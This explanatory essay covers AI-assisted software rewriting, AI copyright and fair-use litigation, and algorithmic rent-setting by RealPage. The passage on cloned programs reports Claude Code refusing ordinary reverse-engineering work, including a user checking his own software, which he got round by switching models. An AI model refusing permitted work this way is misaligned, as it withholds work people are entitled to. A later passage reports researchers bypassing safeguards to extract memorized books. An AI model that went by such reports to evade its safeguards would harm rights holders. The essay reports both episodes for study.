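In October 2026 Brandon Thomas, who runs the software company ArtCraft, released free replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, Illustrator and Premiere. He reportedly made them with Claude Opus 5.5, which had come out on 22 September. According to *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026), ArtCraft describes them as clean-room versions based on public specifications and on watching how Adobe's programs behave. The Photoshop replacement, for example, uses Adobe's published description of the Photoshop file format. Guadamuz cautions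 that outsiders do not yet know how much of the code Claude wrote or whether the clean-room description would hold up.

If the description is accurate, ArtCraft has a better claim than Blanchard to have used a clean room. Adobe does not publish Photoshop's source code, so Claude is much less likely to have trained on it. Thomas called the programs "super early alpha", according to Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening*, and said that fully matching Adobe's features would take a while. ArtCraft has since added a word processor, a spreadsheet, a presentation program and a design tool for engineers.

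The rewrite of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is harder to defend as a clean room. According to Live in the Future's *The Clean Room Doesn't Exist Anymore*, Anthropic accidentally included 512,000 lines of its source code in a public software package on 31 March 2026. Within hours, a developer named Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of the program in Python, under the name claw-code. 12 Grams of Carbon reproduces a description in which Codex rewrote the whole program overnight. Anthropic sent takedown notices to people who had posted the original code but took no action against the rewrite.

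A clean-room version must be written by a team that has not seen the source. Some people called claw-code a clean-room version, but if Codex worked directly from the leaked files, claw-code is much closer to Corbet's translation. Anthropic's decision not to pursue the matter does not show that claw-code is lawful, since a company may have many reasons to avoid an uncertain and very public case. Anthropic might also have a trade-secret claim, because American law can protect a secret against someone who knows it got out by accident, although wide publication may end the protection.

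Software companies normally distribute a program as machine code, which a compiler produces from source code that people can read. Some hobbyists decompile video games, which means working backward from the machine code to source code. In "matching" decompilation, volunteers adjust their source code until it compiles to exactly the same machine code as the original game. That used to take years for a medium-sized game. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that decomp.dev, a site that tracked such projects, announced its closure on 15 October because AI had "broken" the community side of the work. Its administrator complained that people were taking unfinished projects, completing them with AI, and racing to release barely working versions.

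A source-code similarity score would be useless here because the original source is secret and the new source has its own comments and variable names. But copyright also protects machine code, and a perfect match reproduces it exactly. Hobbyists do take steps to reduce the risk. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* reports, citing the games site VGC, that these projects avoid leaked material and a game's copyrighted assets, and that players must supply their own legal copy. This protects the publisher's art and music better than its code. American courts have sometimes allowed companies to decompile a game to learn how to make compatible products, as in Sega v. Accolade in 1992, but Accolade then wrote its own games.

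Some small game studios have complained to 404 Media that people regularly use AI to clone their games without looking at the code. A copyright claim over the code would be weak against such a clone, so the studio would have to rely on its rights in the artwork, text or characters.

AI developers may be starting to restrict this kind of work. In early November, Walled Culture quoted a Tom's Hardware report that Claude Code was refusing some game projects and reverse-engineering tasks when it ran on Opus 5.5. One affected user was checking software he was developing himself, and he got around the refusal by switching to Opus 4.8. Walled Culture expects such limits to push people toward open-weight models and the cloned programs to lead to lawsuits.

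### Who owns the new code

Code that a model writes may have no copyright of its own. The US Copyright Office requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by Stephen Thaler, who had sought copyright in a picture he said his AI system made independently. Because Thaler claimed no creative part in the picture, his case did not settle how much human direction is enough for copyright. Jason Allen has raised that question in a federal court in Colorado, over an image he made with 624 prompts and some editing in Photoshop.

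Blanchard's position is somewhere between the two. He says that he wrote none of the code by hand but was deeply involved in designing, reviewing and testing it. To deflect the question of whether there was any copyright to license, he later replaced the MIT license with 0BSD, which does not require people to keep the copyright notice. Meeker points out that this has no bearing on Pilgrim's complaint, because code that nobody owns can still infringe someone's copyright.

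The loss of ownership hardly affects permissive licenses, which impose few conditions, but it undermines copyleft licenses, because only an owner can require modified versions to stay open. A model could therefore help people escape old copyleft terms while making new ones harder to enforce. Companies have the same problem with proprietary software. For example, Anthropic's takedown notices over Claude Code could be challenged for any part that Claude wrote without enough human direction.

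### Whether copyleft survives

12 Grams of Carbon argues that AI has made license files "effectively worthless", but concedes that the legal theory behind AI clean rooms is untested. Corbet is less certain, but thinks that if a model's rewrite is enough to remove copyleft, copyleft's prospects are even worse than before, and other software licenses could be at risk too.

Meeker thinks very little has changed, because copyright never protected what software does and anyone could always have rewritten a copyleft program. She thinks copyleft was already in slow decline because developers increasingly chose permissive licenses and companies learned to share code without a legal threat. She also doubts that escaping a license is worth the trouble. Whoever rewrites the Linux kernel has to maintain the new version alone, and she cites a Linux Foundation estimate that a private version of an open-source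 project costs an average of $258,000 per release. She expects the most harm to dual licensing, in which a company releases a program under the GPL and sells exceptions to customers who cannot comply with it.

Her argument works well for the Linux kernel, which is huge and changes constantly, but less well for chardet. Chardet's maintainer replaced the original under the same name, so users did not have to choose between an established project and an unfamiliar copy. The $258,000 figure is also based on 5,160 hours of human labor, and the models that reduce the cost of rewriting should reduce the cost of maintenance too. Cloudflare says that one engineer and a model rebuilt Next.js, a popular tool for building websites, in about a week, and that customers already use the result. Next.js has an MIT license, so Cloudflare had no copyleft terms to avoid, but the same method would work on a copyleft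 program.

The website Malus offers to rewrite any open-source project, promising new code with "No attribution. No copyleft. No problems." Meeker considers it a hoax, but 12 Grams of Carbon reports that it takes payment and that someone who tried it on a few simple JavaScript libraries got working code. Malus says its AI systems have never seen the original source, which is hard to believe of any model trained on public code.

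Meeker and her opponents can both be right, because she is mainly describing the law and they are describing what it costs to get around a license. Small, stable libraries with thorough tests are the most exposed to this kind of rewriting, since a model can check its work against the tests and the finished code needs little maintenance. Reed Smith advises companies to rely more on trade secrets, patents and contracts, but that is little help to open-source authors, who publish their code and seldom hold patents.

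The Ship of Theseus license, by the same author as the 12 Grams of Carbon post, is an attempt to close the gap by adding to a project's existing terms. Under the addition, using AI to produce equivalent software counts as making a derivative work, even if the AI had access only to the documentation or the program's behavior. Whether the license applied would then depend on the new software's lineage. But a copyright license can only set conditions on acts that need the owner's permission, and watching how a program behaves and writing a new one usually does not.

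## How copyright courts treat what goes into and comes out of a model

An author who brings a copyright claim over an AI model has to persuade a court that somebody copied their work. A developer copies the work when collecting files and again during training. The finished model may hold parts of the work, and its output may repeat them. Copyright owners have sued over all four kinds of alleged copying, and the same company can win on one and lose on another.

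In the United States, most of these cases depend on fair use, a defense that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on its market. The first factor favors "transformative" uses, which serve a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Britain and Germany have no such general defense and rely on lists of specific exceptions.

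### How the developer got the books

In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued Anthropic over two collections of books. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites and datasets, including Books3. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup in San Francisco ruled separately on Anthropic's training, its scanning of purchased books and its downloading of pirated ones. He held that training was fair use because it was highly transformative, and the authors who sued had not complained of any output that copied their books. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and destroyed. But downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not fair use, and Anthropic had kept some of them even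 after deciding not to train on them. Buying a copy later did not cancel liability for the download, though Alsup thought it might affect the damages.

Anthropic could therefore be held liable for pirating the books, even though the piracy did not make the training unlawful. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, so a jury could have awarded from about $360 million to $72 billion for the same books. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to withdraw or retrain any model.

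Three thousand dollars is far more than a printed book costs, so developers have a good reason to buy their books in future. But a company that has already trained on pirated books can pay and keep the model. Some scholars would presume that any model derived from an infringing one also infringes, but Alsup's ruling includes no such presumption.

Two days after that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court took a different view of downloading in Kadrey v. Meta. He thought a judge should consider Meta's downloads in light of the training they were for, not as a separate use. He found the training to be fair use because the authors had too little evidence of market harm, but warned that authors with better evidence would often win. In June 2026, thirteen authors asked for permission to appeal, pointing to the differing rulings, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question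 For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

Many websites use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs not to collect certain pages. In December 2025 Judge Stein ruled in New York that ignoring this file does not violate the federal ban on circumventing technical protections. Barry Sookman (2025) describes this as the first ruling on the point in AI copyright litigation. A website's owner can still sue over the copying itself, but cannot treat the request as a technical protection.

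### The training copy

Thomson Reuters v. Ross is the best test so far of whether an intermediate step can remove copyright restrictions from material. The defendant, ROSS Intelligence, never showed its customers the material it had copied. A contractor had first rewritten the material, and software then turned it into numbers. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that ROSS had infringed anyway. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

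Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a service for searching court decisions. Nobody owns the decisions, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short statements of each point of law that link to the relevant passage. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, described the editors' rules for writing them. A headnote should be at most 800 characters where possible and generally follow the court's language, but still make sense to someone who has not read the decision.

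ROSS grew out of a competition entry by three computer science students at the University of Toronto. They wanted lawyers to be able to ask a question in plain language and get back relevant passages from about ten million decisions. ROSS needed examples of good and bad answers to train the program, so it hired a company, LegalEase Solutions, to write them.

LegalEase and a subcontractor, Morae Global, produced about 25,000 memos. Each had a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions, which the writers graded great, good, topical or irrelevant. They wrote thousands of the questions starting from Westlaw headnotes. For those questions, the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so ROSS benefited from how Westlaw's editors had matched passages to headnotes, as well as from their wording. ROSS then converted the memos into a machine-readable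 format and trained its program on them.

ROSS's expert identified 2,830 headnotes whose memo questions closely resembled the headnote but differed significantly from the underlying decision. That difference matters because a question that only repeated a judge's words would not be evidence of copying from Westlaw. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, reviewed them and found 2,243 headnotes for which no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

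Using a contractor did not help ROSS. On appeal, it did not dispute that LegalEase and Morae had copied headnotes, or that it was responsible for their actions. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, Thomson Reuters had earlier refused ROSS a license and argued that going to LegalEase afterward was bad faith. ROSS had also tried to get into Westlaw directly. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts the court's description of an attempt to use an investor's login, and of an employee who posed as a solo lawyer when asking about an account. The court thought this counted against ROSS, to whatever extent good faith still matters to fair use.

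Turning the headnotes into numbers did not help ROSS either. It had argued before Bibas that this was only "intermediate copying", a step on the way to a product that contained no headnotes. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he rejected the argument and distinguished earlier cases in which courts had allowed such copying, including Sega v. Accolade and Google v. Oracle. The appeal court accepted that the intermediate step arguably changed the purpose of the use slightly, but not enough. According to Brinsa, the court weighed the four factors as follows.

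| Factor | Favored | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Thomson Reuters | Both companies used headnotes to help people find relevant law |
| Nature of the work | ROSS, slightly | Headnotes are published and largely factual |
| Amount copied | Thomson Reuters | ROSS took more than it needed, and each headnote is a complete work |
| Effect on the market | Thomson Reuters | ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw |

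On the third factor, ROSS said it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or about 22,000. The ruling covered about a tenth of that number, so the share at issue was even smaller. The court cared more about whether ROSS had needed the headnotes. Accolade had needed Sega's code to make compatible games, but ROSS could have written its questions from the ten million free decisions it already had, and used headnotes because that was easier.

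In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), the law professor Matthew Sag argued that Bibas had not properly dealt with the closest precedents, in which courts had allowed companies and libraries to copy whole works to detect plagiarism or make books searchable. Sag thought Bibas came closest to distinguishing them when he noted that ROSS retrieved decisions for users much as Westlaw does. The appeal court gave a fuller answer, reasoning that Google's book search had a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, while ROSS set out to replace Westlaw, advertised against it and won over some law firms.

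This addresses the precedents but not the source of the harm. ROSS competed with Westlaw as a search service, not by offering better-written headnotes, and copyright does not protect a way of searching. If the harm came from a rival search engine that worked well, it is hard to say how much of it came from copying the editors' expression.

*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), published by Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes access to knowledge, argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong and did a disservice to fair use. Under the merger doctrine, if there are only a few ways to express an idea, copyright does not protect any of them, because protecting the words would amount to protecting the idea. A rule of law is a good candidate for merger when an editor must state it accurately in 800 characters and stay close to the court's own language. But the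 memo writers followed the wording of the 2,243 headnotes even though the judges had put the point quite differently, so there was at least one other way to say it. Whether a handful of ways is few enough for merger is a matter of degree, and the court left open whether a headnote that repeats a decision word for word would have any protection.

The ruling's importance for chatbots is also in dispute. Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's program could only return existing passages, not write new text. But a post by Madigan (2026) for the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for copyright owners, is headlined *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Lawyers expect to test the court's reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw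 Content Fight*. The reasoning most threatens a company that trains on a competitor's material to sell the same service. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has thousands of uses that don't compete with any particular book.

### Whether the model is itself a copy

If a trained model contains copies of books or songs, everyone who distributes the model may be distributing those copies, and the original developer's fair use defense may not protect them. This depends partly on memorization, or how much of its training text a model can reproduce.

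Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this in models whose parameters anyone can download. They gave a model 50 tokens (words or word fragments) from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so for passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book. That is a demanding standard. The probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for an even chance the model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average:

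0.986^50 ≈ 0.5.

The figure was only 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the case against Meta. Most books the researchers tested had figures much closer to that than to Harry Potter's. A model can hold nearly all of one famous book and almost nothing of thousands of others, so it is risky to generalize from either case. This variation also makes it harder for authors to sue as a group.

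Companies that sell access to a model can add filters and train it to refuse. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested these safeguards by giving commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asking for more. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. Without any bypass, they recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. They recovered 4.0% from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue. The GPT-4.1 figure reflects the refusal more than what is in the model's parameters, so a low extraction rate is weak evidence that a model has not memorized a book.

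A week apart in November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions about whether a model is a copy.

The London case was Getty v. Stability AI. Getty Images, a photo agency, complained that Stability had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of its pictures. Getty dropped its claim about the training for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain. It also dropped its claim about the output after Stability blocked the prompts concerned. Its remaining argument was about the model itself. British law forbids importing or dealing in an "infringing copy", and Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was one because making it had involved copying Getty's pictures.

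On 4 November Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model's parameters, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she found that Stable Diffusion was not a copy of Getty's pictures, however Stability had made it, because it did not store them and never had. The model's size makes it plausible that most pictures were not stored. An early version takes up a few gigabytes and was trained on around two billion images, which leaves about two bytes per image. That is too little to store them all, but the model could still store some that appear many times in the training data.

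Getty won a narrow trademark claim because early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with something like a Getty watermark. The model had learned to draw the watermark as if it were part of a photograph. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had produced in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. On 11 November the regional court disagreed. It found that the lyrics were too long and complex to have come out by chance, so the model must have memorized them. The court treated this memorization as a reproduction under German law, even though the lyrics existed in the model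 only as probabilities, because OpenAI's system could turn them back into lyrics.

OpenAI also relied on the exception for automated analysis of text and data that came up in Kneschke's case against LAION. The Munich court thought this exception covers copies a developer makes for analysis, but not copies that remain in the finished model. OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

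The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA showed the Munich court that the model could output the lyrics, while the London court had no comparable evidence about Getty's photographs. If Getty had shown that Stable Diffusion could reproduce a particular picture almost exactly, Smith's reasoning would have been harder to apply to that picture. The courts still disagree on the legal question of what counts as storage. The Munich court found it enough that the model could reproduce the work. By that test, Monolith's mixed files would presumably count as storing the work too.

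### Missing notices in the output

GitHub and OpenAI trained Copilot, a tool that writes code, on all the public code on GitHub. In Doe v. GitHub, several anonymous programmers complained that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code "essentially verbatim" without the license notices they had published with it. They wanted to represent everyone in the same position.

The plaintiffs sued under Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law about copyright enforcement online, rather than for copyright infringement. Section 1202(b) protects copyright management information, meaning the author's name, license terms and similar notices attached to a work. It forbids people to intentionally remove or alter this information, or to distribute works knowing that someone has removed it without permission. They must also know, or have reason to know, that this will encourage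 or conceal infringement. Damages are $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so the total can grow quickly when a tool writes code for millions of people.

The district court at first let part of the claim go ahead because the programmers had properly alleged that the companies designed their tools to leave the notices out, according to Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024). But Judge Jon Tigar later dismissed the claim twice. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024) reports that he thought Section 1202(b) covers only identical copies and that the programmers had not plausibly alleged that Copilot produced any.

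The programmers appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. In their brief, *Doe 1 Appellant Brief April 9 2025* (2025), they argued that the section's text, context and purpose do not support a rule about identical copies. STM, an association of academic publishers, joined the Authors Guild and other groups in backing them, and argued that the rule especially undermines protection for written works, which are vulnerable to alteration.

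On 16 September 2026 the appeal court ruled for the companies. Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of injury to bring the case, but their own account of how Copilot works defeated their claim. On that account, Copilot uses statistical patterns to create a new work that never had a notice, rather than deleting the notice from an existing copy of someone's program, so there is nothing to "remove or alter".

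If one person deletes the notice from a copy of a program and Copilot writes the same lines for someone else, the two files could be identical. On the court's reasoning, only the first was made by removing a notice. Skala's point about identical files applies here, except that the file's history helps the company that built the model rather than the copyright owner.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had supported GitHub, argued that Section 1202 applies when someone removes information from an existing work, not when the information is missing from a new one (EFF, 2025). Otherwise, it said, the courts would be creating a right to attribution that Congress never passed. After the ruling, EFF's *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) called it a big win for internet users and programmers. EFF's argument is persuasive,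 because the programmers who sued were seeking large damages for output that they had not claimed was infringing. If similarity alone were enough for liability, anyone who writes a similar function without a notice would have reason to worry.

Six months before the decision, Bersh (2026) proposed a compromise in the *Stanford Law Review*: courts would hold a model's developer liable under Section 1202 only when the output exactly matches training data, because the loss of the notice is then clear and technically avoidable. Like EFF, Bersh wants to keep the section narrow, and does not want it to settle the larger fair use question by accident. But Bersh treats an exact copy without its notice as a removal, while under Miller's reasoning it seems to count as a new work. Bersh's reading better fits the programmers' loss, which was the credit attached to their code. However, a developer could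 easily evade the proposed rule by having the model rename one variable.

Courts outside the Ninth Circuit do not have to follow its decision. Barry Sookman reports that Stein, in the ruling that dealt with robots.txt, also allowed a claim that OpenAI intentionally removed copyright management information. That ruling came nine months before the Ninth Circuit's decision and meant only that the claim was legally tenable. Within the Ninth Circuit, Anthropic cited the decision a day after it was issued, in music publishers' case over song lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

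The decision did not resolve the programmers' other argument, that the companies had removed notices from their code while preparing it for training. This would be closer to ordinary removal, because the developer starts with a file that has a notice and ends up with one that doesn't. The court refused to consider the argument because the programmers had not properly raised it earlier (Law360, *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*).

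Even a well-prepared claim over removed copyright information may fail if the training is fair use. In the authors' case against Meta, the federal court for the Northern District of California reasoned that fair use is legally not infringement, so Meta's removal of copyright information could not have helped or concealed any. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a judge in California also dismissed a 3D artist's suit accusing Meta of removing such information from training images, but let the artist try again. The claim could do better where a court follows Ross and finds that the training was not fair use.

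Owners can still bring an ordinary infringement claim over output that copies their work, and Stein let such claims proceed too. The developer may respond that the user who requested the output is responsible. In the song lyrics case, the publishers accuse Anthropic of copying the lyrics to 499 songs in training and in Claude's answers. PayAuthors reports Anthropic's reply that users, not Anthropic, commit the deliberate act that produces any lyrics Claude writes. The Munich court rejected a similar argument from OpenAI because the users had entered only simple requests and the lyrics came from the model that OpenAI had trained and run. The American court had set a hearing in the Anthropic case for 21 October 2026.

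### The tests behind the rulings

In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge Alsup looked at how Anthropic got each collection of books and why it kept them. Two scans of the same text could therefore differ in legal status, and the quality of the resulting model did not affect his ruling on the pirated library.

Ross is harder to classify. An output test would have cleared ROSS, because its customers saw only public court decisions. The court traced the headnotes back through the memos, which is part of what a lineage test requires, and then judged ROSS by its purpose in copying them. But it did not hold that everything derived from the headnotes was off limits. The infringement was complete when the contractors copied the headnotes into the memos, so the court did not need to decide whether the trained program infringed too. ROSS had already shut down its service in 2021. The court applied mostly a conduct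 test, with enough tracing to prevent a company from hiding its conduct behind a contractor.

The courts in Getty and GEMA both applied an output test to the model itself, considering whether it contains or reveals the original works. Getty had asked for a lineage test, under which Stable Diffusion would have been an infringing copy because of the copying that went into it, but Judge Smith refused to apply one. The Munich court in GEMA did not need a lineage test because it could compare the songs with the model's output.

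In Doe v. GitHub, the programmers lost under a narrow conduct test. The companies had trained Copilot on their code and its output resembled that code, but the statute forbids removing a notice, and the court found that nobody had done so by generating new code. Bersh would replace this test with a strict output test. The programmers' two remaining claims are for breach of contract and do not require proof that anyone removed a notice. They depend on what the companies agreed to when they used the code. The chardet dispute might depend on the same question if Pilgrim ever sued on the license as a contract.

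## Pricing software that pools competitors' data

American antitrust law mostly applies a conduct test. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, most plainly agreements between competitors about prices. Courts call price fixing illegal per se, which means that a plaintiff has to prove the agreement but not that it did any harm. Two landlords break the law if they agree to charge $2,000, but not if each chooses that rent after seeing the other's advertisement.

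Competitors can also break the law by exchanging information without agreeing on a price. In United States v. Container Corporation, makers of cardboard boxes told each other, on request, what they had most recently charged a particular customer. They had not agreed to charge the same price, but in 1969 the Supreme Court held the exchange illegal because it kept prices from falling as they otherwise would have. The Court later made clear that such exchanges are not automatically illegal. Under the rule of reason, judges weigh the likely benefits and harms, and they worry most about data that is recent, private and specific.

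Government guidance for health care providers from 1996 said that regulators would not normally challenge a survey of competitors' prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data was more than three months old, and every published figure combined at least five providers. Companies in other industries followed the same conditions when sharing data. The Justice Department withdrew the guidance in February 2023. Doha Mekki, then a senior official in its antitrust division, argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms can make old data more valuable to competitors.

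### A guy named Bob

Competitors can fix prices without speaking to each other if they all deal with the same intermediary. This is called a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, where the intermediary is the hub and its dealings with each competitor are the spokes. Companies often share suppliers and consultants, so the plaintiff must also prove a "rim", an understanding among the competitors that they are acting together.

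The classic case is Interstate Circuit v. United States. In 1934 the manager of a chain of Texas cinemas wrote to eight film distributors, demanding among other things that they make other cinemas charge at least 25 cents for films past their first run. Every letter listed all eight recipients. The distributors mostly complied, and nobody produced evidence that they had discussed it with each other. The Supreme Court held in 1939 that no such evidence was needed, because each distributor knew that the plan depended on the others and joined it anyway.

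In a 2017 speech, Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, suggested testing how antitrust rules apply to software by replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob isn't allowed to collect confidential pricing plans from everyone in a market and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either.

The test rules out the excuse that a computer chose the price. It also allows a lot of software, since Bob is allowed to read public advertisements and sell advice to several rival landlords. Its weakness is that it assumes software is no more dangerous than a person doing the same job, even though Bob could not reprice several million apartments every morning. The test also doesn't help with algorithms that raise prices without any shared data, because there may be no one in Bob's role to accuse.

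### RealPage's daily recommendation

RealPage, based in Texas, sells software that recommends rents to the owners and managers of large apartment buildings. CRE Daily's *RealPage Landlords Settle Rent-Fixing Claims for $218M* traces the litigation to an investigation that the news organization ProPublica published in 2022. Renters sued that October, and the Justice Department and eight states followed in August 2024. The department closed a separate criminal investigation without taking action, according to Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Settles Its Algorithmic Price-Fixing Case Against RealPage* (2025). (Wilson Sonsini is a law firm that represents a defendant in the renters' case.)

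The government alleges in its complaint that competing landlords give RealPage confidential data, including the rents on their signed leases, other lease terms and occupancy. Signed rents are more useful to a rival than advertised ones because they include unadvertised discounts. The government also alleges that RealPage gathered information by calling or emailing landlords, in what the company called market surveys. RealPage denies the allegations.

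RealPage trained models on the pooled data to predict how demand would respond to different rents, and fed current data into those models to calculate each day's prices. Each landlord received a recommended rent for each floor plan or apartment. The recommendation reflected what neighboring landlords were charging, although the landlord did not see a list of their rents.

Landlords could reject a recommendation, but according to the complaint, RealPage made rejecting one harder than accepting it. An auto-accept feature adopted recommendations without anyone reviewing them, and RealPage's pricing advisers followed up with managers who deviated. Other features limited how far rents could fall. Open Markets Institute's *RealPage Claims Berkeley Ban on Algorithmic Rent-Setting Violated Its Free Speech* describes a separate lawsuit by Arizona, which alleges that landlords who deviated too often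 risked losing the software.

RealPage replies that its customers "always have 100% discretion" and that the software recommends increases, decreases and no change, according to Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). Arizona alleges that landlords followed the recommendations more than 90% of the time, while the Justice Department's complaint put acceptance at 40% to 50%. Even at the lower rate, the software could have a lot of influence on rents, because a manager who rejects a recommended rent of $2,100 may still charge $2,090.

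The complaint's best evidence of what landlords understood is their own remarks. One said that RealPage's algorithm "uses proprietary data from other subscribers to suggest rents and term", and added, "That's classic price fixing". Such a remark helps to prove the rim, the agreement among the landlords themselves, because it suggests that a customer knew its rivals were also supplying data and saw that as a reason to buy.

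### Why leave an apartment empty?

Property managers traditionally tried to keep their buildings full. But a landlord can earn more by charging more and accepting some empty apartments. Suppose a landlord raises rents by 5% and lets 3% fewer apartments as a result. Its revenue changes by a factor of

1.05 × 0.97 = 1.0185,

an increase of about 1.9%. With 100 apartments at $2,000, monthly revenue goes from $200,000 to $203,700, even though three apartments are now empty.

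How many tenants leave depends on what comparable buildings charge. If they still charge $2,000, ten tenants might leave instead of three, and revenue would drop to $189,000. The landlord comes out ahead only if at least 96 of the 100 tenants stay. If the other buildings raise their rents too, tenants have fewer places to go, and the increase is much more likely to raise revenue.

Each landlord would then be tempted to undercut the rest. One that dropped its rent to $2,060 and filled all 100 apartments would collect $206,000, more than it earns by charging $2,100. A group of landlords can keep rents high only if something discourages undercutting, which is why the features that limited price cuts matter so much to the government's case. The designers of a program that only forecast demand would have no obvious reason to make lowering a rent harder than raising it.

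ProPublica found that one landlord, Camden Property Trust, benefited from emptier buildings after it started using YieldStar, one of RealPage's programs, in the mid-2000s. Camden's tenant turnover rose by about 15 percentage points in 2006, but its revenue grew by 7.4%. Its chief executive later said that "driving revenue and pushing people out" had brought in $10 million. This shows that the strategy can be profitable, but not that Camden coordinated with anyone, since a landlord that had been charging too little would also have earned more by raising rents on its own, even as tenants left.

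### What happened to rents

To separate these explanations, the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim worked out by hand which management companies had adopted pricing software and when. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), they matched this to data on American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. They found that the software made landlords more responsive to demand. Buildings that used it charged more than others in the same market when demand was strong and less when it was weak.

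They then tested for coordination. From estimates of how renters choose between buildings, they calculated what landlords would charge if each maximized its own profit and if users of the same software maximized their joint profit. Actual rents fit the joint-profit case better. They estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of each of 4.2 million affected apartments, or roughly $1.3 billion a year in total.

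In December 2024 President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers published a higher estimate of the cost to renters in buildings that used the software, an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in 2023. In Atlanta the figure was $181 a month. The council used an economic model of how much rents rise when landlords who had competed for the same tenants start pricing together. Because the model assumes coordination, the estimate is not separate evidence that landlords coordinated.

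Calder-Wang and Kim's test is better evidence on that point, but it depends on their model of demand being roughly accurate. Landlords also chose whether to adopt the software, and those who did may have differed from the others in ways that don't appear in the data.

RealPage says it often recommends cuts, which fits the finding about weak markets. This does not refute the finding about coordination, because even a cartel lowers its prices when demand collapses. RealPage also blames high rents on a housing shortage, according to CRE Daily. The shortage is real, and $25 or even $70 a month is a small part of most rents. But a shortage affects every building in a city, so it does not explain why rents are consistent with joint pricing among users of the same software.

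### The Justice Department's settlement

On 24 November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage. In *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, Albertson and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick describe a distinction between "runtime", when the software calculates a rent, and the earlier training of its models.

| Subject | What RealPage agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Live recommendations | Use only the landlord's own data and public information |
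| Training | Use competitors' confidential data only if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease |
| Geography | Build no new model that analyzes confidential data for any area smaller than the whole country (three existing models may keep using state and regional variables) |
| Auto-accept | Let landlords configure and override it, and offer them no incentive to accept recommendations |
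| Price cuts | Remove or redesign features that limit decreases or favor increases |
| Market surveys | Stop collecting confidential data through calls and emails |
| Meetings and advisers | Keep competitors' confidential data out of client advice, and trends drawn from it out of meetings |
| Oversight | Accept a court-appointed monitor and submit an antitrust policy for approval |
| Other cases | Cooperate with the department's case against landlords |

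Under its settlement with the Justice Department, RealPage pays no fine and admits no wrongdoing. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the settlement protects renters by barring the software from relying on competitively sensitive information when it sets rents. That description is accurate for live recommendations, but it omits that the settlement allows the software to be trained on such information once it is a year old.

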